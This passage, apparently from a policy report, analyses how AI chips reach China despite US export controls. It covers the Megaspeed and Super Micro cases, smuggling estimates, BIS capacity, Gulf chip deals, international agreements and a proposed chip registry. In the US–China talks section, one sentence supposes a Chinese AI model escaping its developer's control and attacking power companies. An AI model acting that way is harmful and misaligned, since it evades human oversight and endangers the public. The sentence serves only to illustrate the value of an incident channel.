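The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Bosch shipped goods worth about $72 million to Huawei, so its maximum penalty was at least $144 million, and it agreed to pay about a quarter of that.

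A criminal violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but only if the authorities can take the defendant into custody. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Singapore and Malaysia say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a US request to either would probably have to cite a crime such as fraud or making false customs declarations. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

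Adding a company to the Entity List takes much less proof. BIS describes the test as reasonable cause "based on specific and articulable facts". Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote on each case. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a company listed by mistake may find it hard to get off the list.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and was inactive before it took its current name in March 2023. CNN, citing trade records, reports that Megaspeed has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites a figure of more than $4.8 billion over two years.

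Some of the chips appear to have come through a reseller. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* relays a CBS News report that Airvres, a California company with a Chinese parent, exported at least $5.6 billion of chips between April 2024 and February 2026 to two companies in Malaysia, one of which belongs to Megaspeed.

*The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had allegedly made its chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China (recounted in Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Sending the chips to China without a licence would have broken US law. But Chinese companies could mostly rent chips in Malaysia or Indonesia legally until November 2026, unless BIS is right about what "for an entity" has meant since 2023.

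| Question | Established | Alleged or reported | Denied or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Chinese companies use the chips abroad? | Megaspeed builds data centres and rents out computing power | Chinese customers used its chips in Malaysia and Indonesia | Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls |
| Did chips go on to China? | The United States, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating | Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips there | No authority has announced a finding that it did |
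| Did Nvidia stop supplying Megaspeed? | Nvidia put it on a block list in June 2025 | More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware arrived afterwards | Nvidia says the block is still in place |

Bloomberg linked the data centres where it found the GB300 rack to Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang), a former head of Megaspeed. But it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware there.

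### Three investigations of one company

In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June, BIS officers working with local authorities checked Megaspeed's site in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice departments described this work in a joint statement in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

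Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 but learned of the US interest only on the day of the check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). So the two governments had investigated the same company for about four months without coordinating.

The Singapore police are investigating whether servers declared as going to Malaysia went somewhere else. They need records from abroad, including from Super Micro, which supplied servers and, according to Singapore, gave "limited cooperation". Singapore says it has asked US authorities several times since September 2025 for help with Super Micro and has received little. The United States would benefit from a thorough investigation, so it is odd that its authorities have not done more to get a US company's records to Singapore.

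In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences related to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local affiliate, Speedmatrix, re-exported chips without the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025. Officials had visited data centres that Speedmatrix used, but the trade ministry says the visits were routine and that it never cleared the company (The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry has not announced any finding of wrongdoing.

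Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections and hired a US law firm to count its chips. A full inventory would be useful evidence if investigators could check it themselves.

### The block and the blacklisting

Nvidia's block did not stop the shipments. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, most of it listed as containing Blackwell chips, according to shipping records described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The newspaper says Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia has argued it had the US Commerce Department's permission.

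The shipments may have been legal, because in early 2026 companies could normally send chips to Malaysia without a licence. Nvidia may also have stopped its own sales while resellers kept selling. In either case, an internal block list works much less well than a public restriction that every seller can see.

The US government could have required a licence for sales to Megaspeed much earlier. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Investigators sometimes delay such a step to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed knew of their interest after BIS visited in June 2025.

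On 23 November 2026, 17 months after that visit, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, called the inclusion of its Singapore subsidiary a mistake (Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*). The department had added no companies to the list since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the department had held back more than 100 other listings as the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

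Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would have almost no effect on its purchases of Nvidia chips, because the Commerce Department had left out a designation that extends US rules to more foreign-made goods. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. That seems right, and the omission matters more for weaker chips and networking equipment made abroad.

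The listing also prompted Malaysia's trade ministry to say it would advise data centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies. This advice could affect chips Megaspeed already has, which the US listing cannot remove.

Nvidia went further than the listing required. According to Freedom Bunker, it told manufacturers on 26 November to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A halt that broad also cuts off customers who are not suspected of any breach.

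Congress is now examining the delay. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman has also asked for a list of all "is informed" letters BIS has issued since January 2025. The list might show whether BIS warned other sellers about Megaspeed.

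### Super Micro and other cases in court

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, alleging that they conspired to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and to conceal this from inspectors. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

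One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027 (UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, remains a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior managers did not know of the scheme.

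Singapore's cases concern fraud, because its courts do not enforce US export controls. Prosecutors allege that the defendants misled server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. In July 2026 the police announced further charges against four people and charges against four companies (Singapore Police Force, 2026). In November Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware). The charges remain allegations, and it is unclear how many of the 917 servers, if any, reached China.

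In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, with smuggling 74 servers worth nearly $40 million to China (The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*). Its government wants to make the unauthorised export of advanced AI chips to China a separate crime. Such a law could allow Taiwan to prosecute people whom US prosecutors cannot extradite.

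### How many chips get through

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted and argued that AI servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. By December 2026 he had told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Estimates of chip smuggling to China vary enormously. Grunewald and a co-author estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The research group Epoch AI, cited by CNN, estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million for 2025. Tom's Hardware mentions about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips that year. The short seller Culper Research claimed in May 2026 that Chinese users accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's chip sales, through illegal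 diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

| Estimate | Basis | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 | Public evidence of smuggling | Very wide range |
| 290,000 to 1.6 million chips in 2025 | Indictments and investigative reports | Most smuggling may leave no public trace |
| About $1 billion of chips in 2025 | Press reporting | May include only the deals that reporters found |
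| About 20% of Nvidia's chip sales | A short seller's research | Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls |

To compare the dollar figures with the chip counts, assume that smuggled servers cost about as much as those in the Taiwanese case:

$40 million ÷ 74 ≈ $540,000 per server

If each server holds eight chips, $1 billion would buy about 1,850 servers, or 14,800 chips. That is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's lowest figure. Older chips are cheaper, so the real number could be higher, but price alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

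By the same calculation, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment contained about 7,600 chips. Even if everything the Southeast Asian company bought had gone to China, the total would be about 37,000. So if Epoch AI is roughly right, most diverted chips have never been part of a prosecution.

Culper's figure is the hardest to use because it seems to include Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, some of which was legal and should not count as smuggling. The 20% might be a fair estimate of Chinese demand but a bad estimate of breaches.

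The number of prosecutions does not show the rate of smuggling either. US authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations under the current Trump administration. A rise in that number could mean more smuggling or better detection. Random return requests would give BIS a better estimate, at least for the chips on its list.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025 and roughly 600 staff, who also handled licences and controls on many goods besides chips. One of its export control officers covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration requested $450 million for 2027, about 2.4 times the 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald add that the agency's technology is outdated, which more investigators would not fix.

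Even the larger budget is less than the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks. BIS does not have to match smugglers' spending, because one good database can help with thousands of shipments. It still needs people who can visit a warehouse in Johor at short notice, understand company records and persuade local police to help.

Commerce says its monetary penalties in export control cases have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. This is a weak measure of how well it controls chips, because one settlement with a large company can exceed the penalties from dozens of small cases, and a smuggler's shell company may have no money left to pay a penalty.

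Sellers could do more to find breaches. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, and since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team, according to *The New York Times*. Nvidia has now created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee to oversee export controls. Jensen Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He is right, but a company of Nvidia's size could afford a larger compliance team.

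### Whether raising the cost is enough

Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks can be valuable even if they can be evaded, as long as they make evasion more expensive. Most law enforcement works this way, and the fact that some chips get through does not by itself mean that export controls have failed.

Suppose a smuggler can sell a server in China for 50% more than it cost. If *p* is the chance of losing the server on the way, the smuggler breaks even when:

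(1 − *p*) × 1.5 = 1

*p* = 1/3

At a 50% mark-up, smuggling would remain profitable, before other costs, until the authorities stopped a third of the shipments. At 100%, they would have to stop half. In the Florida case they stopped two of four shipments, but this is weak evidence about smugglers who were never caught. The threat of prison also deters smuggling, though mainly among people who live in, or travel to, countries that might arrest them.

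The Xi'an university paid $62,500 for each H200, a chip that usually costs about $30,000 to $40,000 elsewhere. This suggests that the controls raise prices, though one purchase is not much evidence. Smuggled chips may also come without Nvidia's repairs and support.

If the GB300 rack in Shanghai arrived without a US licence, however, its owner was still confident enough to offer it to a bank as collateral for a loan. US penalties evidently did not worry the borrower or the lender much.

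Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 290,000, more than the 200,000 that the head of BIS said Huawei could make that year. If that estimate is close, smuggling was one of China's main sources of AI chips. Chinese companies would probably have bought many more chips without the controls, so the controls may still have slowed them down, but by much less than the licensing rules suggest.

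Higher prices also deter large buyers more than small ones. If smuggling adds $25,000 to the price of a chip, a military laboratory that wants four chips would pay an extra $100,000, which is unlikely to deter it. A developer that wants 100,000 chips would pay an extra $2.5 billion and have to hide a much larger operation. Before November 2026, it would have had good reason to rent chips in Malaysia instead.

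## What agreements between governments add

In 2025 the United States and Singapore investigated Megaspeed for about four months without coordinating, and Singapore says it has since received little help with an American supplier's records. An agreement between the two governments could have dealt with both problems. Governments have signed several agreements on AI and its supply chains, but few of them provide for all four functions of a supervisory body: collecting reports, inspecting sites, judging compliance and responding to breaches.

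### The Gulf deals

The fullest agreements on chips are those the United States has made with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. President Trump announced an AI partnership with the UAE when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The White House said that the UAE would bring its security rules, including its protections against diversion, closer to American ones. The UAE would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States that November.

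EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States approved two buyers, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department said that both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. At 54,000 TPP a chip, each approval comes to:

35,000 × 54,000 = 1,890,000,000 TPP

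That is about 2.4 times the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE through 2027, not counting data centres approved separately. If Commerce was counting GB300 boards, which carry two AI chips each, the figure doubles.

The two countries began on equal terms, but the UAE now has better ones.

| Term | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Standing status in a published BIS rule | A licence |
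| Approved operators | G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight US companies | Humain |
| Volume | 35,000 GB300s for G42 under the 2025 approval, which probably no longer limits it | 35,000 GB300s |
| Duration | Until 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | BIS can revoke it for a particular product or user |
| BIS officer in the country | Yes | Unclear |
| Investment pledged in the United States | $1.4 trillion | Almost $1 trillion |

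The investment pledges cover far more than AI, and neither government has tied a given sum to a given number of chips.

G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April if they become US companies, but the clause setting this condition has puzzled export control lawyers. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists some possible readings. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American owner. It might also be able to put its most sensitive operations under a separate board with American control. Incorporation would change very little, while a majority sale would mean Abu Dhabi loses its leading AI company. BIS has not explained which reading it intends. If the two companies don't meet the condition, they can ask BIS to renew their status.

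June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, attributes the UAE's better terms partly to its closer defence ties with Washington and partly to compliance. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities against smuggling networks. The officer's presence probably matters more than any clause in the agreement, since the officer can visit a data centre the same week that something looks wrong.

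### What the public can check

The July 2026 rule is public, and it names the approved companies and gives the expiry date. The Saudi terms are much harder to find, because US law keeps licence applications confidential. In both cases, little is publicly known about the security conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement after consulting the US and UAE governments, but outsiders know it mainly from press releases.

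BIS and the sellers do the checking. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) warns exporters that even when they need no licence, they must still make their usual checks on parties, end uses and sanctions, and keep records. The limit on remote access also still applies, for example. If G42 installed 35,000 GB300s and rented more than 222 of them to Chinese companies, its suppliers would need a licence for the next delivery. The threshold is one chip in about 157, so a supplier would need G42's customer records to be confident of its own compliance.

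Strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE in March 2026, so an inspector there also has to allow for chips destroyed in a war.

BIS would judge whether G42 had broken its conditions and could withdraw the company's status if it had. The Emirati government could object through diplomatic channels, but neither country could take the question to a neutral body.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS's reasons for the July rule included the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and the UAE's investments in the United States. These may be good reasons to favour an ally, but they are not much evidence that chips will stay in Abu Dhabi.

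The Trump family's business interests make this harder to judge. BIS promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family. EnterpriseAM adds that another Abu Dhabi investor bought 49% of World Liberty in a $500 million transaction. This doesn't prove that money influenced the approvals, but an outside inspector's report would be much easier to trust than BIS's own assurance that the arrangement is working.

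### The programme for exporting complete systems

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package for a foreign market, including chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments, and the winners can get federal help such as loans, guarantees and risk insurance. They must still comply with US export controls.

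A package of this kind could make oversight easier. If a government in East Africa bought one, the American cloud company running its data centre could see the chips, the customer accounts and at least some of how the models were used, while a company that only sold servers would see just the order.

But the companies would monitor their own customers, and the order created no inspectors to check the companies. The Commerce Department would also promote the packages through one agency and police them through another, BIS. It can withdraw support from a group that misbehaves, but it would be admitting that one of the exports it chose had gone wrong.

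### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most governments with advanced export controls already belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member forum that dates from 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members maintain one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Experts propose changes to the lists, and the group adopts a change only if every member agrees.

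Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members tell each other about some of their refusals and approvals. For the more sensitive goods, a member that licenses a sale should inform the others if one of them has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years. The licensing member does not need their permission, and nobody can overrule it. The group has no inspectors or penalties.

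The list is also a poor fit for AI. It has no equivalent of 3A090, the US category for AI chips. It does include very fast computers, but it measures them by 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI mostly does not. An eight-chip H100 server performs about 270 trillion such operations a second, while a server with eight of the newer B300s manages only about 10 trillion, because Nvidia designed the B300 for low-precision work. The list multiplies the rate by 0.9 for processors of this type and sets the limit at 70 trillion:

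H100 server: 0.9 × 270 = 243

B300 server: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The older machine is therefore far above the limit and the newer one far below it, although the newer one is much better at AI.

Members could agree on a better measure, but Russia is a member, and its veto has made it very hard to add new technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some governments have therefore acted on their own. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making machines under their own laws in 2023, after talks with Washington. Britain, France and Spain adopted similar controls on quantum computers. In September 2024 BIS introduced a licence exception for countries that had put equivalent controls on certain new technologies, which rewarded them for coordinating outside the group. A year later the European Union added several such items to its common list.

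Informal coordination of this kind is quicker, but exporters can no longer check one international list to see what most governments control. It also doesn't solve the problem of membership. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE and China are all outside Wassenaar, so even a unanimous agreement among its members on AI chips would leave out many of the places where companies make, trade and install the chips.

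### Pax Silica

The United States launched a newer group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure. It covers minerals, chips, energy and ports, and aims to reduce dependence on suppliers that might use that dependence as leverage. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, its participants include 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Several participants are chip centres that do not belong to Wassenaar.

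On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relays a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week.

The ten governments agreed on what they want to protect. Their definition of sensitive technologies, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), includes goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Their definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and the digital platforms that manage them. They called protecting both "a shared endeavor".

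The declaration contains no list of controlled chips, no minimum safeguards and no deadline, so Business Today is generous in describing the signatories as committed to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer. On enforcement, the signatories reaffirmed the importance of cooperating on their "respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules.

Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل* points out that the declaration also imposed no trade restrictions. Signing it did not protect countries from American restrictions either. BIS released its remote access rule the next day, and Singapore, a signatory, was among the five countries newly subject to a licence requirement. Israel had also signed, but Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for "authorized" status under the rule. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

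Five working groups are meant to put the declaration into practice. They would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and AI security. The groups were still proposals in mid-November, when participants discussed what they might deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The AI security group could, for instance, agree on a common set of questions for data centre customers, which would be more useful for the chip trade than another declaration.

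The project closest to an inspection is a system that the State Department wants to test in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed approved cargo through customs. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the department had offered up to $50 million, but that the public listing put the programme's total funding at $0. Companies had eight days in August to apply. Even if the system works, it will not check servers shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, because that route does not pass through Panama.

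China objected to the declaration. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that governments should not form closed groups in AI, according to VOA (2026). In July 2026, China launched a rival body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports that it has 37 members, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which are three of the five countries covered by BIS's new licence requirement. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. A BIS officer who wants to visit a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia, needs cooperation from a government that has reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing.

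### The talks between Washington and Beijing

A check on diversion to China would work best with China's help, but the US and Chinese governments have talked about other dangers. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government made clear which incidents would count or what it would tell the other.

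Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He spoke before the two countries' leaders met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The incident channel was not yet working. VOA's sources said senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly.

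The leaders' meeting on 19 November produced one new understanding. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

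BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety. In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is safer to treat the guardrails as an intention until either government publishes them.

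The meeting seems to have settled nothing on chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account. That week, Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones were available. Meanwhile, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against the remote access rule.

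An incident channel could still save lives. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and began attacking power companies, a quick warning from Beijing would help American engineers respond and might stop officials from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the warning would be about the emergency, and the two governments have not agreed to tell each other who bought the chips involved or to let anyone inspect them.

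### World Trade Organization rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can hear complaints about export controls, but its rules are meant to stop governments from restricting trade too much, not to prevent diversion. Article XI of its main agreement on goods forbids most export restrictions other than taxes, including many licence requirements. Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to one country's trade to give the same advantage to every other member. A US rule that lets G42 receive chips freely but makes a Malaysian company apply for a licence appears to breach both articles.

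The United States would answer with Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations: when the action concerns nuclear materials, when it concerns trade in arms or in goods that supply a military, and when it responds to war or another emergency in international relations. The rules for trade in services, which may cover rented computing power, contain a very similar exception.

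The United States argues that only the government taking the action can decide whether the exception applies. WTO panels, which hear disputes first, disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on goods in transit from Ukraine, a panel held that it could examine for itself whether an emergency existed. It also examined whether Russia's measures were plausibly connected to that emergency, and found that they were. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

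China complained to the WTO about the US chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security, and no panel has ruled on the controls.

If a panel did hear the case and ruled for China, it would recommend that the United States change its rules. If the United States refused, and no appeal blocked the ruling, the WTO could authorise China to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Nobody in this process would count the chips in a data centre or check whether a reseller in Singapore had lied. Panels depend largely on evidence from the governments in the dispute. They hear a case only after one government complains about another, so a company that lost a licence would have to persuade its own government to complain.

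The WTO also asks its members to report their export restrictions every two years. The reports help identify which rules exist, but they do not list sales, and Article XXI lets a government withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security.

### Whether bilateral deals are better

A deal between two governments is easier to negotiate than one that needs all 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. Commerce approved the first 35,000 chips for G42 within about six months of the UAE announcement, while Wassenaar's members have failed for years to update their list. The advantage shrinks when the terms have to be written into law. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE framework took 14 months to reach the Federal Register, and that most companies that wanted chips could not use it before then.

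The terms can also vary by buyer. BIS can approve G42 without approving every trading company in Dubai, and can ask more of G42 than it could reasonably ask of a hospital. Wassenaar's members deal with categories of goods, so they can't distinguish between buyers in this way.

Leverage is probably the strongest argument for these deals. The UAE depends on Nvidia for almost all of its access to advanced chips, and AMD and Qualcomm would need the same American approvals to replace Nvidia. Park says that G42 gave up its ties with Huawei. No company has yet made a concession of that size in response to a declaration with ten signatures.

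The same leverage can weaken when the buyer has something the seller's government needs. The UAE is a large investor and an important ally in the war with Iran. If BIS discovered in 2027 that G42 had rented thousands of chips to a Chinese company, officials would have to weigh the future of American military bases before cutting off G42's supply. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. He offers this as a reason to expect the partnership to survive, but it would also make a serious penalty less likely.

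Bilateral deals leave gaps. The UAE agreement gives BIS a working relationship in Abu Dhabi, but if someone ships the chips on to Central Asia, BIS has to start again with another government. The deals also cover only selected companies. Park points out that large Emirati funds still invest in China, and that Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. These facts show how little of a country's technology trade an agreement about one company covers, though they aren't evidence of diversion.

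Agreements between governments favour countries with money and military value. Malaysia cannot offer $1.4 trillion, and an honest Malaysian operator now waits for a case-by-case review while G42 orders without a licence. Richer countries also worry about access. In December 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). She wanted Europe to invest where its dependence was riskiest.

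A new government can also reverse such a deal quickly. G42's present status lasts only 270 days, from 10 July 2026 to 6 April 2027, and BIS can end it sooner. A large data centre takes years to build and pay for. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and some had promised to investigate the Emirati approvals if they did. Soliman doubts that they would reverse American policy altogether, but a lender financing a data centre in Abu Dhabi still has to consider what the next BIS rule might contain.

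The UAE deal is better than any of the wider agreements for finding missing chips, because it comes with an officer in the country and a supplier that can stop deliveries. Its weakness is that the same government sells access, seeks investment and assesses the buyer. Wider agreements could correct this by giving other governments a role in the assessment, but none now in force does so for chip sales.

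| Agreement | Reports | Inspection | Judgement | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE deal | To BIS, under the 2025 approvals | BIS, with Emirati help | BIS | Loss of approved status, blacklisting |
| US–Saudi deal | To BIS, under the licence | BIS; local arrangements unclear | BIS | Loss of the licence, blacklisting |
| American AI Exports Program | Companies' proposals to Commerce | None of its own | Commerce selects the packages | Loss of federal support |
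| Wassenaar Arrangement | Some licence decisions, shared among members | None | None | None |
| Pax Silica | Some information sharing planned | Cargo checks proposed in Panama | None | None |
| US–China talks | Incident warnings planned | None | None | None |
| WTO rules | Export restrictions, but not sales | None | Panels, if a government complains | Authorised retaliation, if no appeal blocks the ruling |

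## Keeping an international account of chips

Governments cannot learn from any agreement now in force how many advanced AI chips exist, who owns them or where they are. A chip registry would provide this information. The office that kept it would record who made each chip, who bought it and who has it today, and would look for chips that had dropped out of the record. This is the least demanding form of international monitoring, because the office would not approve sales or look at what anyone computed.

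The idea of keeping an account of chips came from export control. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces it to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald. In 2024 a Cambridge-led group called for a regularly audited international registry of all transfers by chip producers, sellers and resellers, according to eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*. Registries have since become standard in plans for AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such plans and found that seven include a registry of chip locations.

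### Building the register

The registrar first has to decide which chips count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that technical agencies, trade officials and the main chip-producing countries agree on a definition, using standard performance tests. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for a non-profit registrar, gives arguments for and against including doubtful cases. Including them is safer, because a registrar can drop a chip later much more easily than it can trace one already sold. Leaving them out keeps the register smaller, which could make it easier for companies and governments to accept. Under the proposal, the registrar would stop tracking chips that go to low-risk owners, such as someone buying one graphics card for games. It would keep the shop's order number in case the card later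 turned up in a training cluster.

Each chip then needs a unique identifier. Most makers already issue serial numbers, but a smuggler can move a label from one chip to another. The OHGOOD proposal's preferred identifier is a secret key inside the chip that software can check and that nobody can remove without leaving signs of tampering. A separate security chip to hold the key costs less than a dollar, but an owner could swap it, so the key should be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. That requires new chip designs, so the registrar could start with ordinary serial numbers.

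The manufacturer reports every chip it finishes, but it could hide chips by leaving them out of its report, so the registrar needs a second source. Al Ramiah and colleagues would compare the entries with factory logs, shipping documents and the purchase records of large buyers. Memory shipments provide another check, because each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from three companies. If the manufacturer reported 100,000 chips, they would need 500,000 stacks. If the memory makers had sent the packaging plant 520,000, the plant would have to show 20,000 spare or spoiled stacks, or explain up to 4,000 unreported chips.

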